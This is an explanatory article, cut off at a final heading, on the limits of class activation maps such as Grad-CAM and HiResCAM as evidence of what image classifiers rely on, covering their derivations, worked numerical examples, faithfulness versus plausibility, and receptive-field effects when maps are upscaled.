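# Limits of class activation maps as evidence of what a deep network attends to

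## What a class activation map computes and what readers take it to show

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which regions of an image raised a classifier's score for a particular class. Software usually lays it over the image in colour. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa and the class "cat", the map should show red over the cat and blue over the cushions. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique, and dozens of variants have followed. The term "CAM-style map" covers the original and its variants.

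People use these maps because a model's accuracy doesn't show what it responds to. A model that finds tooth decay on X-rays with few errors may be responding to the decay, or to a marker that one clinic's machine prints in the corner. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 dental studies that included some form of explanation or interpretability. Of these, 36 used Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, and for 17 of the 36 the review lists only a qualitative evaluation of the explanation. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which did not select studies for offering explanations, covers 127 studies, of which 47 described any explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM.

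### From an image to a class score

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class. Zhou and colleagues worked with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and puts the total in a new grid. The total is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle.

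Each such output grid is a feature map, or channel, and each position in it is a cell. Each of a layer's many filters produces one channel, and the next layer runs its own filters over all of them. The network typically also sets negative values to zero and shrinks the grids, so each channel in a late layer has few cells, and each cell responds to a wide area of the picture. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, the last 1,024 grids each measured 13×13 or 14×14 cells.

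Global average pooling then replaces each of the 1,024 feature maps with its mean. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight learned for that class and adds up the results to give the class score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the class scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and can serve as probabilities.

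Average pooling discards location, because the mean is the same whether the high values are at the top left or the bottom right. The feature maps still contain location just before pooling, which makes the class activation map possible.

### The same score as a sum over cells

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The class score is a weighted sum of channel means:

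$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can sum over channels first and over cells afterwards:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. This step involves no approximation, because the map displays the terms of a sum that the network computes anyway. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling step as a sum instead of the mean used here, which only rescales the map by $Z$. They also set the linear layer's bias, a constant that the layer can add to each score, to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. If a network keeps its bias, the map does not show it, because the bias does not belong to any cell.

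A small example with a 2×2 grid and two channels illustrates the arithmetic. The weights for "cat" are 3 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, and the weights for "dog" are 1 and 2.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

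The score for "cat" is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 when computed from the pooled features, and (12 − 4 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 5 when computed from the map. With these two classes alone, softmax turns scores of 5 and 4 into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Replacing the −4 in the map with zero, as many later variants do, raises the map's mean to 6, which no longer equals the score.

The two maps peak in different cells even though the image and the feature maps are the same. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a real photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

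The main numerical evidence in "Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" concerns locating objects. The paper draws a box around the largest connected region of cells above 20% of the map's maximum, and compares it with boxes drawn by people. Its best entry had a top-5 error of 37.1% on a standard localization benchmark, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes. That is a striking result for a network trained without them. But the benchmark measures overlap with the object, and a classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, so a map that correctly marked the water would score worse.

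### Networks without the pooling layer

The derivation needs a network in which global average pooling and one linear layer come directly after the last feature maps. Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input through its own weight. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and trained the altered networks further. AlexNet's top answer was then wrong on 51.1% of validation images, up from 42.6%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to reduce this to 44.9%. The map also describes the altered network, so anyone trying to diagnose the original network still lacks an explanation of it.

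*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for a particular final layer and for retraining. It computes each channel's weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the channel's cells. The method also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture. On a network with the final layer that the original method requires, it produces the same map up to a constant factor, except that it sets negative values to zero. On other networks, the map's cells do not necessarily add up to the class score.

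### What "attends to" can mean

Researchers describe these maps as much more than a list of terms. Zhou and colleagues described the highlighted regions as "used by the CNN", and wrote in the abstract of the conference version that their approach "exposes the implicit attention of CNNs". Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the heatmap represents "where the model has to look". A decade later, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, still uses the phrase "where the model looked", although it adds that a heatmap is not a complete explanation. Medical papers take the phrase literally. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* describes Grad-CAM as a way for clinicians to verify whether a model is focusing on meaningful anatomy.

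"The model attends to this region" can mean at least three things: that the region contributes a term to the score, that changing the region would change the output, or that an attention layer gives the region a large weight.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers compute how much each token takes from each of the others, and these proportions are the attention weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network computes attention weights while it makes its prediction, whereas an analyst applies Grad-CAM afterwards. The networks in the original CAM paper had no attention layers, so "implicit attention" was a metaphor. Even in a transformer, a large attention weight gives only the share that one token takes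 from another at one layer. The effect on the score also depends on what that token carries and on all later computation.

A CAM directly supports claims about how much each cell contributes to a class score. In the toy case, the top-left cell contributes 12 / 4 = 3 of the 5 points for "cat".

The map lets us calculate how the score would change if we altered a cell, but not how it would change if we altered the pixels beneath that cell. If we set the top-left cell to zero in both channels and leave the others alone, the score falls by exactly 3, because only a mean and a weighted sum come after it. But each cell responds to pixels well outside its own square, so painting over the top-left quarter of the picture may change the other cells too. Suppose channel 1 goes from 4, 0, 2, 2 to 0, 0, 4, 4 and channel 2 stays the same. The mean of channel 1 is still 2 and the score is still 5, even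 though we painted over the hottest region on the map. Pixels in the top-right quarter, which the map for "cat" marks as negative, might also cause the high value at the top left. These numbers are contrived, but the derivation doesn't rule them out.

To learn what the output depends on, one has to run an intervention test, which means changing the image, running the network again and measuring the difference. Innani and colleagues note that blanking out part of a tissue slide distorts the result, because the blanked area is not tissue. Selvaraju and colleagues compared a Grad-CAM map with a map made by covering patches of a photograph of a cat and a dog. The two looked very similar, and Grad-CAM took far less computation. That is a reason to hope that the map can stand in for the test, but the comparison covers a particular network and image, and only experiments can show whether it holds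 elsewhere.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. For a heatmap, faithfulness means how well the map agrees with what the model's output depends on, and plausibility means how well it agrees with what a person expects the model to use.

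If a classifier recognises sheep by the grass they stand on, a faithful map marks the grass, even though this looks wrong. Most people would prefer a map that marks the sheep, which looks right but is unfaithful. Eshghi and colleagues make the same observation about the CAM literature, where a sharp map can be unfaithful and a faithful one can expose a cue that nobody wanted the model to use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

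In medicine, it is easy to mistake a plausible map for evidence of what the model relied on, because a specialist can often outline the diseased area and compare it with the map. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, warn that agreement with such an outline does not demonstrate that the model relied on the area. The comparison is still worth making because it shows whether the map is plausible, meaning that it fits medical knowledge.

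Faithfulness is harder to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that no one can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. For an image classifier, the intervention test is probably the most direct proxy available, since it at least measures the output.

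### Overfitting, shortcuts and artefacts

When a map highlights something odd, people tend to say that the model has overfitted, and sometimes they are right. Overfitting means that a model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and so performs worse on new data from the same source. For example, a classifier trained on a few hundred bird photographs might associate the label "wren" with an oddly bent twig in one of them. The twig doesn't help it classify new photographs from the same garden, so it is less accurate on them.

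A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but not in the setting where the model will be used. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. The model can do very well on new photographs from the same source, because they also show cars on highways, but it fails on a car in a living room. A drop in accuracy on new data from the same source therefore suggests overfitting, but a model that relies on a shortcut can show no such drop.

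An artefact is a feature of the heatmap that comes from the method or its code rather than from the model's use of the image. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Grad-CAM on a standard vision transformer that had correctly classified an image of a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some of the maps from the final layer were nearly blank. The final classifier in such a network receives only one extra token, which doesn't represent any patch, so the patch tokens at that depth don't affect the score and their gradients are zero. A reader who took a blank map literally would wrongly conclude that the model had identified the breed without using the photograph.

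## How channel weights can mark regions the model did not use

The nearly blank maps from the vision transformer leave out regions that affected the score. Grad-CAM can also make the opposite error and colour a region that had no effect. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, while some networks weight the same channel differently in different places. Anyone with the code can check whether a particular map could have this fault by looking at the network's head, the layers between the feature maps and the output.

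### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM step by step

Both methods start from gradients. For class $c$, channel $k$ and the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, the gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score rises as the value in that cell increases, with all other cells in the layer held fixed. If the gradient is 2, a small increase in the cell raises the score by twice as much, and if it is 0, a small change in the cell doesn't affect the score. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all cells.

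Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over its $Z$ cells and uses the result as the channel's weight. It multiplies the whole channel by that weight, adds up the channels cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G_c(i,j) = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted only evidence for the class, and because maps that kept those values sometimes marked more than that class. They usually took the map from the last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between responding to meaningful parts of objects and preserving position.

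Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

For display, software then sets negative values to zero and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, as it does for Grad-CAM.

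For example, suppose a single channel has two cells, both with the value 4, and the final layer multiplies the left cell by 2 and the right cell by 0.

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
| Final-layer weight (also the gradient) | 2 | 0 |
| True contribution to the score | 8 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 8 | 0 |
| Averaged weight | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 |

The right cell could hold any value without changing the score, yet Grad-CAM marks it as strongly as the left one. A better channel weight wouldn't help, because multiplying (4, 4) by any single number gives two equal values.

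Other numbers give worse results. If the activations are 0 and 4, the channel contributes nothing to the score, and Grad-CAM marks only the cell that the network does not use. If the activations are 4 and 4 but the weights are 3 and −1, the true contributions are 12 and −4. The average weight is still 1, so Grad-CAM again shows (4, 4) and marks the cell that lowered the score as strongly as the one that raised it. With weights of 2 and −2, the average is zero and the channel disappears from the map, although it contributed 8 in one cell and −8 in the other.

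Draelos and Carin explain that within each channel, Grad-CAM can keep or invert the feature map's pattern, but it cannot rescale or flip individual cells. A real network has hundreds of channels, and their errors may add up or partly cancel, so the formulas alone don't show how inaccurate a real map is.

### When HiResCAM matches the score

Some networks flatten the last feature maps into one long list and pass it to a single fully connected layer. That layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. Write $w^c_{k,ij}$ for these weights and $b_c$ for the bias. The class score is then

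$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}$$

This is linear in the cell values, so the gradient for each cell is simply its weight, and the bias drops out. Putting the weights into the HiResCAM formula gives

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} H_c(i,j) = S_c - b_c$$

HiResCAM shows the terms of the score grouped by location, as the original CAM does for networks with global average pooling. This is the core of Draelos and Carin's proof that in such a network HiResCAM marks all the locations that increase the class score and only those. Grad-CAM replaces each $w^c_{k,ij}$ with the average over the channel, which the network does not compute.

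The HiResCAM paper draws an analogy to ordinary regression. In the model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the coefficients describe the model in general, and the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain the result for one case. HiResCAM displays the equivalent products. However, the proof is about cells and does not establish which pixels a cell represents.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives HiResCAM another way, from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Each player receives the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join. Cai treats each cell as a player and the model's output as the result. If one approximates the output by a linear function around the current feature maps, each cell's Shapley value equals its value in the HiResCAM map before negative values are removed. The class score of a network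 that ends in one fully connected layer is already linear in the feature maps, so the approximation is exact.

### Global average pooling removes the difference

The two-cell example needs a final layer that weights the same channel differently in different places. A network with global average pooling can't do this. Its score is a weighted sum of channel means, so the gradient for a cell is the channel's weight divided by the number of cells:

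$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it over the cells does not change it. Before negative values are removed, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both equal the original CAM divided by $Z$, and rescaling for display removes that factor.

Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the architectures with this ending. These are some of the most widely used image classifiers, so the result considerably limits their own criticism. A Grad-CAM map read from the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet or DenseNet does not have the averaging fault, and HiResCAM would produce the same map. Gradient averaging is therefore not a reason to dismiss such a map, although the map may mislead for other reasons.

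The equality holds under weaker conditions than the proof assumes. The score depends on a channel only through its mean, whatever layers follow the pooling step, so all of the channel's cells must have the same gradient. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, for example, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malicious programs into images and classified them with MobileNetV2, a small CNN, followed by global average pooling, a hidden layer of 256 units and an output layer. Their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed by 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average and by 3 × 10⁻⁷ at most, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about what one would expect from rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

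Pooling explains the match better than the small size of the last grid (7×7 cells), the reason Bhavikatti and Stamp give. Pooling forces the maps to agree on a grid of any size, and without it they can disagree on a grid of only two cells, as in the example above. Bhavikatti and Stamp's result also shows why agreement between the two methods doesn't establish that either is complete. With a hidden layer after pooling, the maps are identical, but their cells no longer have to add up to the class score.

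The type of pooling also matters. Global max pooling keeps only the highest value in each channel, so only one cell receives a gradient. For a channel with values 4 and 2 and a class weight of 3, the score is 12, all from the first cell. HiResCAM gives (12, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3 and 0 to 1.5 and gives (6, 3), which marks a cell that the network discarded.

### Earlier layers and deeper heads

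Draelos and Carin say that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM comes with a guarantee in any other case. These cases include networks with several fully connected layers and no pooling, such as the standard VGG networks. They also include a ResNet when the map is taken from an earlier layer, because later convolutions can use the same channel differently in different places. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gave consistently class-specific maps with such a guarantee for an arbitrary network or layer.

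The trouble with a deeper head is that a gradient describes only small changes. Imagine a head with one hidden unit that computes

$$S = 10 - \max(0,\; 10 - 2x_1 - 2x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the values of two cells. The score rises with both cells until it reaches 10 and then stays there. At $x_1 = x_2 = 4$ it has already levelled off, so both gradients are zero, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are blank. But setting one cell to zero lowers the score to 8, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The network plainly depends on these cells, and leaving out the average does nothing to reveal it.

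Cai defends averaging with an argument that applies to such networks. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, whereas activations preserve the layout of the image, so it may be better to take location from the activations and only one number per channel from the gradients. This is reasonable, since an average over 196 noisy gradients is steadier than any one of them. But averaging also smooths out real differences between places, and a reader who sees only the finished map cannot tell whether it removed noise or real differences.

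Some researchers choose HiResCAM for practical reasons, even for models its guarantee doesn't cover. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife detection in aerial photographs, applies HiResCAM and the related method LayerCAM because both avoid averaging over the grid, which matters when an animal covers a small part of the picture. For one of its models, the Faster R-CNN detector, it takes the maps from the last block of the feature extractor. The detector has several more layers after that block, so the proof for a single fully connected layer doesn't apply.

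Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. If two channels contribute 8 and −8 to the score in the same cell, HiResCAM shows 0, the cell's net effect, while LayerCAM shows 8. Cai uses the Shapley value to argue that one should remove negative values only after summing the channels, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

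Testing the fault directly requires a network that is known to ignore part of its input. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built one in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16, so that the final feature maps measured 14×14 cells. In the first of the network's three fully connected layers, they fixed all the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so that only the top five rows could affect the output.

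Cells in the top five rows respond to pixels well below their own position, so the output can still depend on more than the top five-fourteenths of the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these connections back through the convolutions and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows have no path to the output. They call this strip, which is 24% of the image, the dead zone.

The network still works fairly well. On the standard ImageNet validation set, its first answer was correct for 66.5% of images and its first five answers included the correct class for 87.0%, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

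They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. The join is visible, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator produce pictures of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped them so that one lay mostly in the dead zone. In both sets, the dead zone therefore contains something that resembles the predicted class but cannot have influenced the prediction.

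Their measure divides the size of the map inside the dead zone by the size of the whole map. Size here means the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \text{map in rows 171 to 224} \rVert_2}{\lVert \text{whole map} \rVert_2}$$

Scores range from 0, for a map with no colour in the dead zone, to 1, for a map with all its colour there. The results below are multiplied by 100, with the spread after the ± sign. Because the measure uses square roots, a map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49 on this scale, although the dead zone is only 24% of the image.

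| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method except HiResCAM put colour on a part of the image that the network could not use. Stretching the small grid over the image can't explain this, because the lowest row of cells that the network uses is the fifth of fourteen, far above the dead zone. The colour must come from cells with zero weight, as in the two-cell example.

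A map with a Grad-CAM score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared intensity in the dead zone, so the score is less dramatic than it may look. The bottom strip of an animal photograph often shows feet and grass, which may produce weaker activations in any network, so the gap between 22.7 and 49 does not show that Grad-CAM partly detects the mask. A row for the unmasked network would have helped to separate these explanations, but the table has none.

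HiResCAM's perfect score of zero confirms only that it leaves disconnected cells blank. A cell with no connection to the output has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the rest of the head does. The experiment doesn't test whether HiResCAM ranks the connected cells correctly, and a deeper head can cause errors in that ranking. This network has three fully connected layers, so the proof for a single layer doesn't cover it.

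Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights. They set the weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and show that, with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value in that half is still above zero wherever the image isn't black. This result is weaker than it may appear, because the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the weighted sum in a cell in the lower half. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average has to be positive.

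They defend the choice of one fully connected layer by noting that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet pools its feature maps before that layer, and networks that do this have no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero. The theorem and the experiment apply to networks that flatten their feature maps, as VGG does. Few such networks ignore a quarter of the picture entirely. The weights in an ordinary VGG would probably vary by location, so its map would be wrong to varying degrees and the errors would be harder to detect.

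### Other ways to choose the weights

Apart from HiResCAM, the other methods in the table were mostly attempts to improve on Grad-CAM's weights. Eshghi and colleagues treat CAM methods as identifying different things, with Grad-CAM finding the feature maps that locally support a score and Score-CAM finding the activation masks that preserve the score when the network runs again. The four best-known alternatives work as follows.

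| Method | How it sets a channel's weight | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Averages the positive gradients after rescaling them with second and third derivatives | Gradients |
| Score-CAM | Stretches the channel over the image as a mask, runs the network on the masked image and compares the resulting class scores | One run per channel |
| Ablation-CAM | Sets the channel to zero and measures the relative drop in the class score | One run per channel |
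| EigenCAM | Uses the main direction in which the activations vary (the first principal component), without reference to any class | Activations only |

All four methods apply one number to a whole channel, so none of them can turn (4, 4) into (8, 0). In the two-cell example, Ablation-CAM sets the channel to zero, which lowers the score from 8 to 0, a drop of 100%. The channel's weight is therefore 1, and the map is (4, 4), the same as Grad-CAM's. Ablation-CAM measures the channel's importance correctly, by intervening on the network, but its map still assigns half of that importance to the wrong cell.

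XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by the cell's share of the channel's activation before averaging. This makes the channel's total contribution correct, but the method then spreads that total over the cells in proportion to their activation, which again gives (4, 4). Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights whose combined mask gives the highest class score when applied to the image. Its scores of 32.7 and 32.0 are the second worst in the experiment, after EigenCAM's.

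EigenCAM did about as badly as a uniform map because its weights depend only on the feature maps, and the mask is in the head. The calculation therefore can't distinguish a cell that the head uses from one that it doesn't use. EigenCAM also produces the same map for every class, so it can't explain why a network predicted one class rather than another.

The methods that run the network again did slightly better than Grad-CAM here, but the differences were small compared with the variation between images, and these methods are slow. Cai reports that Score-CAM takes more than 32 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, a medium-sized network, while Grad-CAM takes 30 minutes.

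HiResCAM avoids the shared weight, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues also object to it. The bottom nine rows of its grid are zero, so once software has stretched the grid over the image, the map is blank from pixel row 89 down. This blank area covers 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image has no effect on the network's output. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, more than a third of the image, can change the output.

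The objection is sound, but it concerns a different step. HiResCAM correctly shows that the bottom nine rows of cells contribute nothing. The error arises when a reader assumes that each cell represents only the pixels it covers, because cells in the fifth row also respond to pixels much further down the image. Grad-CAM has the same problem, but here its misplaced colour happens to hide it. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) repeats the table of results without this objection, so a reader who knows only the shorter version may think better of HiResCAM than the full experiment warrants.

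### Why the less faithful map can look better

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on everyday photographs labelled with 20 classes. They replaced the global average pooling in a ResNet and a DenseNet with an extra convolutional layer and a fully connected layer, because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps.

Their first measurement is the distance between each map and the true contributions to the score. HiResCAM's distance is zero for every class by definition, because in these networks the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's mean distance was above zero for all 20 classes in both networks, and in the modified ResNet it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. So the errors in hundreds of channels do not simply cancel out in a trained network. It is hard to judge from these distances how much the maps would mislead a person.

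Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the modified ResNet, without revealing which method had produced which map. Both maps in a pair were for the same image and class. Five workers judged each pair, answering which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. In total, 42 people gave 3,750 answers.

For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and better focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's as better focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps from the modified ResNet also overlapped slightly more with human-drawn outlines of the objects, but this overlap does not measure faithfulness.

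These networks show a measurable gap between plausibility and faithfulness. HiResCAM shows the terms of the score and Grad-CAM does not, yet people who choose by appearance would usually choose Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM discards information about location and so emphasizes certain channels more, which may happen to cover more of the object. They base this on worked examples, so it is only a guess about the mechanism. They also recommend Grad-CAM's larger maps for a different task, outlining objects when the only training labels are for whole images.

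The error can be serious in medicine. Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall, while the HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the network relied on the wrong regions and rejected it for a fault it didn't have. These are selected examples, so they show that such a mistake can happen but not how often.

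Averaging can also hide regions the model did use, and there is some sign of this in the crowd workers' answers. Potted plants were the clearest exception to the general pattern. Workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in only 22% of answers and HiResCAM's bigger in 68%. In one photograph that Draelos and Carin reproduce, Grad-CAM suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the picture also raised the score. Here the averaging hid the network's use of the surroundings, which someone looking for a shortcut would want to find.

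## How a coarse grid is stretched over the image

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both produce a small grid of numbers. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224×224-pixel photograph to a final grid of 7×7 cells, so software has to enlarge the map by a factor of 32 in each direction before laying it over the picture. This assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it, which is only roughly true for convolutional networks. There is less reason to expect it of vision transformers.

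### From 49 cells to 50,176 pixels

The software matches each cell to the 32×32-pixel square in the same part of the image. Filling each square with one colour would produce a mosaic, so most programs use bilinear interpolation. This places each cell's value at the centre of its square and gives every other pixel an average of the values at the nearest centres, with closer centres weighted more. A pixel halfway between the centres of two neighbouring cells with values 8 and 0 gets 4.

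Interpolation makes the map look more precise than it is. If one cell has the value 8 and its neighbours are 0, the colour fades to nothing at the centres of the neighbouring squares, so a single cell becomes a spot 64 pixels wide. The spot's outline contains no information about the shape of anything in the photograph. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, point out that bilinear interpolation can leave crosses and diamonds in the map. They also object that this method links a pixel only to the nearest cells, although more distant cells may depend on that pixel too.

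### Which pixels can affect a cell

A cell's receptive field consists of all the input pixels that can influence it. Its width depends on each layer's filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, which is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Write $r_l$ for the width of the receptive field after layer $l$ and $d_l$ for the distance between neighbouring cells, both in pixels of the original image, and start with $r_0 = d_0 = 1$. Yang, An and Xu (2022), in *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification*, use this recursion:

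$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, d_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = d_{l-1}\, s_l$$

A filter three cells wide covers a cell and one neighbour on each side. Each neighbour lies $d_{l-1}$ pixels away, so the receptive field grows by twice that distance. Layers that shrink the grid increase the distance, so every later layer adds more to the field. The values for the first six layers of VGG-16 are as follows.

| Layer | Calculation | Field width | Distance between cells |
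|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 + 2 × 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2×2 pooling, stride 2 | 5 + 1 × 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3×3 convolution | 6 + 2 × 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3×3 convolution | 10 + 2 × 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 2×2 pooling, stride 2 | 14 + 1 × 2 | 16 | 4 |

Over the other nine convolutions and three pooling steps, the receptive field grows to 196 pixels at the last convolution, where the grid is 14×14, and to 212 pixels after the last pooling step. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) also report 212 pixels for VGG-16 in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

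The same arithmetic explains the dead zone in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose altered VGG16 used only the top five rows of a 14×14 grid. The receptive field of a cell in the fifth row ends at pixel row 170, which leaves exactly the 54 rows they found had no effect.

In VGG-16's final 7×7 grid, the central cell can depend on the whole image except a six-pixel margin around the edge. Even a corner cell can depend on a 122×122-pixel square, about 30% of the image, but the overlay assigns it a square that covers 2%.

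ResNets have still larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. A 483-pixel field is more than twice as wide as a 224-pixel image, so even a corner cell in that ResNet-50 can depend on every pixel. Implementations of ResNet differ in detail, and *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives 427 and 971 pixels for the versions in torchvision, a widely used software library. With a 427-pixel field, a corner cell misses only a strip about ten pixels wide along the two far edges.

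The centre of a receptive field may also lie away from the centre of its cell's square. Araujo and colleagues show that in a network that shrinks the image 32 times, the fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on if every filter has an odd width and every layer adds a matching border. The torchvision ResNets meet this condition, but interpolation places their cells at about 16, 48 and 80, so the overlay sits half a cell too far down and to the right. This shift is small compared with a field of 427 pixels, but it could move a hot spot from a small lesion to the tissue beside it. In VGG-16, which pools over windows two cells wide, the two sets of centres coincide.

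### Where most of the influence comes from

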